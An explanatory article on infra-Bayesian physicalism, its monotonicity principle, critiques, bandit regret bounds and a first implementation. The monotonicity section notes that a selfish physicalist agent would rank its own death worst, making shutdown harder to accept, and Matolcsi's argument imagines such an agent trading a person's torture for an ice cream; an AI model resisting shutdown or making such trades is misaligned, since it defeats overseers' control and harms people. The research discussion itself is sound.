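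Let Γ be the set of computational universes and Φ the set of physical states. A hypothesis Θ is an infradistribution on pairs (*y*, *x*), with *y* from Γ and *x* from Φ. Kosoy and Appel build Θ from a-measures whose scale and offset add up to 1, and they call these a-measures contributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total probability can be less than 1, and the missing probability counts as a reward of 1. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

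Suppose the hypothesis is that the robot stands in a red room and the green room is empty. The physical state *x* is 0 or 1, depending on which hand goes up, and it always equals Red's output. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about both outputs. Θ then consists of every contribution on the four pairs (00, 0), (01, 0), (10, 1) and (11, 1).

### The bridge transform

The next step is to work out which programs this universe runs. The bridge transform adds a third variable α, a set of computational universes. It contains those that the physical world leaves open. If α is {00, 01}, the world settles that Red outputs 0 and leaves Green's output open, so the universe runs Red and does not run Green. A contribution θ on triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

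1. θ(*y*, α, *x*) > 0 only if *y* ∈ α.
2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(*y*′, *x*) = Σ { θ(*y*, α, *x*) : *s*(*y*) = *y*′ and *y*′ ∈ α }.

The first condition means that the world never contradicts the true outputs. The second is a test in which the function *s* changes the outputs of programs in any way. The test deletes the weight wherever the new outputs contradict what the world has settled, then drops α. The original hypothesis must still allow whatever remains.

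Suppose that both outputs are 0 and the left hand goes up. The α that contains all four universes fails the test. When *s* changes the outputs to 10, which is in α, the test keeps the weight and moves it to the pair (10, 0). In that pair Red outputs 1 but the left hand goes up, which Θ forbids. The α {00, 01} passes. Changing the outputs to 01 gives the pair (01, 0), which Θ allows, and changing them to 10 or 11 leads outside α, so the test deletes the weight. Every other α that passes also fixes Red's output, so the universe certainly runs Red.

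Kosoy told Filan, informally, that a universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. Some cases are intermediate. If a faulty arm follows Red only 90% of the time, the left hand goes up with probability 0.9 when Red outputs 0 and 0.1 when it outputs 1. This is the same as an arm that follows Red 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random, and the transform gives a probability of at least 0.8 that the universe runs Red. The world can also establish a fact about two programs without running either. If its only trace of them is a lamp that lights when their outputs agree, a lit lamp gives α = {00, 11}.

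All this depends on Knightian uncertainty. Suppose that the agent instead gives each output of Green a probability of 1/2, while the green room is still empty. To leave Green open, a contribution must put weight on an α that includes both outputs. If all its weight is there, some *s* moves all of it to universes in which Green outputs 1. Those universes then have a total weight of 1, but the hypothesis allows only 1/2. A contribution with no missing probability passes only if it fixes Green's output everywhere, as if the universe ran Green. Any weight on "not run" requires at least as much missing probability. Kosoy summarizes this by saying that with ordinary probabilities, "more or less, all programs are always running". For the same reason, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2 if the agent is certain of the answer.

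### How the agent finds itself and what it values

A physicalist agent needs no bridge rules because it knows its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it asks whether the universe described by the hypothesis runs its program on the input "red room". In the example, the universe does run the program on "red room", but whether it also does so for green remains open. The agent can mostly ignore hypotheses in which the universe never runs its program, because its choice makes no difference there. Hypotheses that explain the agent's existence, as evolution does for humans, therefore have more influence on what it does.

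To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the contributions in which its program acts as the policy prescribes, and takes the worst case among them. It does this for each hypothesis and then averages the results using its prior, as before. Ordinary probabilities would also cause trouble here, because they would make an action look better the less likely it was. An agent that was 90% sure it would raise its left hand would have at most 0.1 of probability left when it considered raising its right, and the missing 0.9 would count as a reward of 1, as in the Nirvana trick.

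The agent takes responsibility for a history only if the universe also ran its program at every earlier step and the program really chose the actions in that history. Without these conditions, the agent would have to allow for the possibility that someone might run its program with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative.

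Rewards also depend on computations, through *y* and α. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's program. An agent that wants diamonds needs some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a meaning, and it wants the universe to run computations that simulate that physics with many diamonds. Its goal still makes sense if it later discovers that the universe consists of quantum fields. A drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a perfect simulation of it.

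The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and the next begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, but it is unclear how many copies there are when a single server computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires.

As a check, Kosoy and Appel proved that their method gives the usual value of a policy when a real boundary separates the agent from its environment and nothing simulates the agent in situations it never meets. If Omega simulates the agent in such situations, the value can differ, because a selfish physicalist counts the simulation's experiences as its own.

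### The monotonicity principle

In the robot example, α = {00, 01} leaves Green's output undetermined, but α = {00} also passes the test, and in that case the universe runs both programs. In general, the agent can be certain that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a more detailed description of the same world might reveal computations that the coarse one missed, such as a program running on something smaller than quantum fields.

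Murphy can always add programs, which has an unwelcome effect on values. Suppose a selfish agent dislikes the red room and likes the green one. Each situation is worth only as much to the agent as the worst situation in which at least the same programs run.

| Programs the universe runs | Reward the agent would assign | Reward that affects its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Red only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
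| Green only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent now has no reason to keep itself out of the red room. This is an example of the monotonicity principle, under which a physicalist agent must act as if running a computation never had negative value. Such an agent always ranks the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and never considers things worse because another, disconnected world has been created. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, which makes it harder to get the agent to accept being shut down.

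Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the theory could then model humans as agents, Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." The 2021 post lists several possible responses, including accepting the principle and arguing that humans are not perfect physicalists. It also suggests that an AI built on the principle might do little harm, because it would err mainly when it had to choose between destruction and something worse, or when it had a reason to create several separate worlds, some of them bad. Kosoy and Appel warn that they may have overlooked other failures.

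### Matolcsi's argument and Kosoy's replies

David Matolcsi, a critic of infra-Bayesianism, argues that the problem also arises outside physicalism. The argument depends on one moral assumption, that the badness of torturing *n* perfect copies of a person in the same way grows more slowly than *n*. Physicalism assumes an extreme version of this, in which copies after the first add nothing to the badness.

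Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent accepts the trade because it assumes the worst about everything it can't observe. It plans as if the insides of quarks already held vast numbers of copies of this torture, so one more makes almost no difference to it. It also assumes there are no hidden ice creams, since those would be good, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value.

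Suppose *n* identical tortures have a disvalue of 100√*n* and the ice cream has a value of 1. The first torture has a disvalue of 100, but if a million copies already exist, one more adds only 0.05. A Bayesian might also believe in a vast universe full of copies, but would have no reason to expect more tortures than ice creams. Matolcsi grants that counting every copy in full would block the argument, but thinks the problem would still point to a serious weakness in the theory.

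Kosoy first replies that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. This is right, and it is a good answer for infra-Bayesianism in general. Suppose the agent gives half its prior weight to a law that rules out hidden copies. The expected loss from the torture is then about 50, and the agent refuses. As with the meteor, the agent needs a law that limits what Murphy can do. This law has to come from the prior because it concerns places the agent will never observe.

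The reply doesn't work for the 2021 version of physicalism, because the bridge transform in that version builds this uncertainty into every hypothesis. Kosoy defends that choice by arguing that it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description. She conjectures that this matters for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

Kosoy also says that the theory is a research direction and that nobody should build a powerful AI on it now. That removes the immediate danger, but a theory that misdescribes human values would still be a poor basis for an AI that has to infer them. The last reply mentions "transcartesian" agents as one of several ideas for explaining or avoiding the principle, but it doesn't show that this idea works.

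### Physicalism without monotonicity

About a year after the 2021 post, Kosoy reviewed it and found it largely up to date. She had made little progress on its open problems and had found no new ones. She called the conflict between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. Physicalism was still her best guess about naturalized induction.

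The review also pointed to PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposed alignment method in which an AI would use the bridge transform to find the agents that preceded it, identify its user among them, and act on that user's values. Kosoy has since renamed it "Physicalist Superimitation", and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents it as a hypothesized protocol.

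Kosoy also sketched an interpretation of quantum mechanics for Filan, in which each measurable quantity has the usual quantum probabilities and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. Because of the monotonicity principle, Murphy picks the correlations that require the fewest computations, and Kosoy believes this reproduces the standard predictions with a single universe instead of many. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the idea with examples and theorems but describes the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative".

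Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) made the main advance on monotonicity. It presented a new "conservative" bridge transform, for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics. The transform starts from the contributions in which the world determines as little as the hypothesis permits, and adds only what consistency requires. In the robot example, the agent can now conclude that the universe does not run Green. It can therefore treat some computations as bad, and a selfish agent no longer has to judge a world only by how well its best-off copy does. The transform also removes Matolcsi's hidden tortures, unless the hypothesis allows a physical state that contains them.

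Under the older transform, making a hypothesis more precise never added possibilities about which programs run. The newer transform lacks this property. Ogren gives a counterexample with two computational universes and one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which computational universe is correct concludes that physics settles nothing. If it then learns that the first is correct, it concludes that physics settles this fact, a possibility it had ruled out.

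Kosoy and Appel had noted a similar escape in 2021, but they expected the loss of this property to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody yet knows whether they were right, because physicalism still has no learning theory. Ogren calls this its biggest remaining hole. A learning theory would require a definition of regret for physicalist agents and a proof that some agent can keep that regret low.

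## What has been proved and tested, and what do alignment researchers make of it?

Infra-Bayesianism has a learning theory for Cartesian agents. Most of its results concern a simple kind of problem, in which the agent repeatedly faces the same choice and its actions have no lasting effects.

### The robust bandit game

In the classical bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine "arms", each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. In a robust bandit, an adversary can change these probabilities within limits that the learner has to discover.

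Kosoy and Pathak define the game with a set of arms, a set of outcomes, a known reward function and a class H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. The adversary first picks a true hypothesis *h** from H and keeps it secret. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from the credal set *h**(*x*).
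3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward.

Let V* be the highest expected reward that any arm guarantees under *h**. The regret is

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward over T rounds]

Aryal and colleagues use an example with two arms, where each success gives a reward of 1. The first arm succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The first arm guarantees an expected reward of 0.3 per round and the second 0.4, so the benchmark V* is 0.4. If the adversary sets the first arm's probability to 0.7 and the second's to 0.4, a learner that always plays the second arm averages 0.3 less per round than the first arm would give, but it has no regret because its expected reward matches V*.

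Learning theorists more often compare a learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points to a family of multi-step problems in which regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The maximin benchmark avoids this result. It is also less lenient than it may look, because several hypotheses can be true at once, so the benchmark rises when the environment is more favorable. If the first arm in fact never drops below 0.6, and H contains a hypothesis with that lower bound, a learner with low regret for every hypothesis must earn about 0.6 a round.

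With finitely many arms, a simple strategy is enough. The learner can play whichever arm has the best average so far and try the others more and more rarely, as Matolcsi (2023) explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Suppose the adversary makes the first arm pay 0.7 for a while as a lure. The learner then earns more than the benchmark. If the adversary later cuts the payout, the arm's average falls until the second arm looks better, and the learner switches. The learner's earlier extra earnings offset what it loses before switching.

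### From √T regret to efficient learners

A regret bound shows how fast the learner catches up with the benchmark. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) proved that, for a large class of linear problems, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T. If the constant is 1, the learner loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round, and at most 0.001 a round over a million rounds. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit was already known.

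In a linear problem, arms and outcomes are points in space, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. The equations might fix one coordinate of the average and let the adversary choose the others.

The theorem also requires that the line or plane these equations describe is never tangent, or almost tangent, to the outcome set. Suppose the outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1, and an equation confines the average to a vertical line. If the line is tangent to the disc, the average has only one possible position. Moving the line inwards by 0.01 lets the average be up to 0.14 above or below that position. A small error in the learner's estimate of the equation could therefore cause a much larger error in the worst case.

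In April 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the theory beyond linear problems. They adapted the "decision-estimation coefficient", which measures how well a learner can combine earning reward with gathering information. One version is

dec(H, M̄) = min over *p* of max over M ∈ H of { V_M − E_p[*v*(*a*)] − γ·E_p[D²(M̄(*a*) → M(*a*))] }

Here M̄ is the learner's current estimate, *p* gives the probabilities with which it chooses each action *a*, and *v*(*a*) is the reward that *a* guarantees under M̄. V_M is the reward that the best action guarantees under hypothesis M, and γ sets how much lost reward a unit of information is worth. D(Ψ → Φ) measures how far the set Ψ extends outside the set Φ. It is zero when Φ contains Ψ, because data from Ψ can then never refute Φ. If the coefficient is small, the learner can choose its actions so that they test any hypothesis under which it would lose much reward.

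For linear robust bandits, this method keeps the √T rate and reduces the dependence on Z, the dimension of the hypothesis class, from Z² to Z.

The method also covers reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), compared with an earlier bound of about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 40 episodes for 10 states and 400 million for 100 states.

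Neither paper showed that a learner could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak presented a learner for linear problems in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and its regret still grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

In a simpler version, the learner plays one arm for *n* rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible, and enlarges the ellipsoid when an average falls outside. It then picks the arm with the best worst case among those possibilities. It never has to learn about outcomes the adversary could produce but doesn't. Regret is at most about *n* + T/√*n*, or about T^(2/3) when *n* is T^(2/3).

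Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner can handle them unless P = NP. The efficient case is therefore close to the limit of what can be learned efficiently, and learners for richer worlds will probably need approximations or some other special structure.

### Traps and the choice of decision rule

Bandits have no traps, meaning actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose that under one hypothesis, going left on the first move brings the highest reward forever and going right brings the lowest, while under a second hypothesis the rewards are swapped. No policy has low regret under both. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do in such cases, although the real world is full of traps, "most notably death".

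Kosoy has proved that an agent can learn any class of finite-state laws in which it can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. "Learn" here means that the agent's average regret approaches zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. The condition excludes traps. The theorem doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

Kosoy has also asked whether learnability could justify maximin. A decision rule gives each policy a score based on that policy's credal set. Maximin is learnable for suitable classes of laws, and so is any fixed weighted average of the worst case and the best case. Rules whose score never falls when the set grows, which in effect assume that nature cooperates, are also learnable. But adding the worst cases for two different reward functions does not generally give a learnable rule.

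Nobody knows whether any other learnable rules exist. Kosoy thinks that if none do, this would be a new argument for maximin. The argument would be incomplete, since it would not rule out the averages that give some weight to the best case.

### Performance outside the hypothesis class

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to help in environments that no hypothesis describes completely. Matolcsi called the general guarantees for such environments "pretty weak" but better than the classical ones. The main example uses square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any perfect square above 1.

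Suppose the agent sees a sequence of bits with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. For illustration, say it loses 1 point for each 1 and 0.3 points each time it takes a useless action. The agent can't influence the bits, so it should never take the useless action. Now consider a flawed policy that takes this action for as long as the bits follow the square-free pattern. If the hypotheses are ordinary finite-state models, the flaw hardly affects regret, because under every hypothesis the pattern will almost certainly break soon. A policy with this flaw can therefore satisfy a classical guarantee of low regret, even though a natural process could produce the pattern.

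An infra-Bayesian agent can have the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the rest is unconstrained". Against a sensible agent, Murphy's best option is to make all the other bits 1, and the agent then loses 0.67 points a step. Against the flawed agent, Murphy does better by following the square-free pattern. About 61% of the bits are then 1, and the agent also takes the useless action every time, so it loses 0.91 points a step in total. The flawed policy therefore has a regret of about 0.24 a step under this law, and a learner with low regret cannot have the flaw.

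The protection requires a law that is close enough to the truth. If the agent's only law allows anything, Murphy can make every bit 1. The agent then loses a full point at each step, so Murphy has no reason to follow the pattern, and the flaw causes no regret.

Unexpected good luck causes a similar problem. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that touching a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and none of its laws can explain why Murphy would allow this. The agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid the stove.

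This is because a regret bound limits the agent's total loss but doesn't constrain each choice. Suppose the best guarantee in the agent's hypothesis class is 0.4 a round, but the agent earns 0.6 a round for 1,000 rounds. It could then earn nothing for the next 500 rounds and still have no regret.

One remedy would be a law that limits the average harm from everything except the stove. Matolcsi objects that such a law must specify the period for the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of bad luck can violate the law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the agent might have to spend half its life testing the law, which is incompatible with the definition of learnability.

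Kosoy first replied that an agent must sometimes touch the stove in order to explore, just as early chemists had to try things that looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already learned about the stove, and Kosoy agreed that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching it. She expected natural algorithms to avoid the stove unless some plausible hypothesis recommended touching it. She proposed a stricter criterion but withdrew it because two laws can both be true without sharing an optimal policy. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to treat the matter as settled.

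Matolcsi also reports a result that weakens one of the original motivations for the theory. Solomonoff induction is an idealized Bayesian method that considers every computable sequence and favours those with short programs. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that if every even bit of a sequence is 0, this method learns to predict those bits, whether or not a program can compute the odd ones. A Bayesian can therefore sometimes learn a partial regularity without a complete hypothesis about the world. However, Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and Matolcsi did not know whether a similar result holds when the even bits are random with a fixed bias.

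### The first implementation

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures, which are the corners of the full set. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. As a check, they gave the agent a single a-measure in four ordinary bandits, and its behaviour matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

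In the two-armed interval bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent knows the intervals and always plays the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents used for comparison were each certain that the success rates were at one corner of the allowed region, so some chose the first arm. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the second arm, like the infra-Bayesian agent, since the average success rates are 0.5 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test, and would keep playing the second arm even if the first always gave a higher reward.

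The agent also did as well as possible in a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. It takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both boxes when it is below. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test shows that the decision rule works but not whether the agent can learn.

The last experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret here compares the agent's reward with that of an agent that knows the true world.

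| Chance that a world is risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent thus avoided the losses of a Bayesian with a very wrong prior, but did no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, a regret of 39.6 means the agent played the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Once it had learned which arm was better, it avoided that arm because any trap would be there.

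The Bayesian's failure also required an extreme prior. Under the same reading, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10*q* if the world is risky with probability *q*, and the worse arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm whenever *q* was above 4%.

The implementation handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and it doesn't achieve the √T regret rate of the theorems. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds remain linear, so the average loss per round might not shrink.

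### Attempts to explain the theory

Few people have been able to judge the mathematics. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (January 2021), adamShimi praised Kosoy and Appel's gift for intuitive explanation but found their posts very dense and hard to understand fully. Two years later Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics and had studied the theory for three months, reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the original sequence. Another reader said they had given up on several introductions but still suspected there was something worth understanding.

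Filan's interviews in 2021 and 2022 made the ideas more accessible. A job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory appeared in March 2022, and a set of exercises and a beginners' video series came out that September. In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. The announcement of the videos has 140 points on LessWrong, while the post with the core definitions has 41, which suggests that many more people were interested in the theory than could follow it.

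Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in May 2025, is now the recommended starting point. In a note they added to their own sequence, Kosoy and Appel advise newcomers against reading it, partly because its notation is obsolete.

### Objections to the mathematics

Besides the monotonicity principle, the main complaint about the mathematics is that it proves too little. In *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, posted on LessWrong the same day as the technical assessment, Matolcsi found many definitions and conjectures but few results that a newcomer would recognize as answers. Matolcsi advised new researchers to try their own approach to these problems before studying Kosoy's.

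In a later exchange, Matolcsi distinguished "internal" results, which develop a framework, from "external" results, which answer questions people would ask without it. Matolcsi counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and the bandit theorems as internal. Kosoy replied that the distinction is blurry, because infra-Bayesianism is meant to be part of a theory of agents, and simple bounds may be necessary steps towards strong ones. By Matolcsi's test, Appel and Kosoy have since produced an external result, because their 2025 paper improved other researchers' bound for learning in robust multi-step problems.

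Another critic argued that the Nirvana trick only returns the answer its designers put in, since it adds outcomes to the problem and then ensures that the agent ignores them. Kosoy replied that the real test is whether an agent can learn. Classical reinforcement learners can fail in repeated Newcomb-like games, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in the pseudocausal ones. This answers the charge of circularity well, though it concerns an ideal learner rather than a practical algorithm.

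Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, worried instead that an infra-Bayesian learner might handle a hard problem of self-reference by discarding every hypothesis that leads to bad results. It would then perform well, but researchers would not learn from it what the correct reasoning is. Demski also asked whether the theory could give guarantees for an agent that has to search for answers with limited computing power. Kosoy hopes for feasible algorithms with provable bounds over a rich class of hypotheses. The 2026 learner is a first example, but its class of hypotheses is narrow.

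### Doubts about relevance

Some doubts would remain even if all the open problems were solved. The case for studying ideal agents is that real systems may approximate them. For example, nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by inspecting its neural network, but perfect play is easy to define, and the program comes close to it.

Matolcsi doubts that this will carry over to the first AI systems that could threaten humanity, and compares them to Napoleon. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but a better theory of rational choice would hardly have helped the British generals to predict him, or his teachers to raise him differently. Matolcsi expects early powerful AI to be a similar mixture of heuristics. Kosoy hopes that researchers will either build AI on principles they understand or learn enough about deep learning to see which ideal it approximates,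 but Matolcsi thinks neither is likely to happen in time.

Another researcher asked what infra-Bayesianism would look like in a system that could compete with modern language models. The suggested answer was to change the later stage of training, in which the model learns to act as an agent, so that the model would generalize more cautiously. The researcher couldn't see how the theory would apply to the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text.

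The theory has also come up in a debate about human reasoning. A 2025 post argued that people often shouldn't assign precise probabilities to the consequences of their actions. A commenter cited infra-Bayesianism to argue that this applies almost everywhere, since almost every environment is more complex than we are. The post's author replied that complexity alone doesn't determine when people should suspend judgment, and doubted that most infra-Bayesians would do so in the post's main example.

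Kosoy is comfortable with a research programme that has no practical applications for a long time. She can imagine regret bounds so strong that any algorithm meeting them would probably be close to general intelligence. The existing bounds cover linear bandits and small tables of states, and no theorem or experiment so far involves a neural network.
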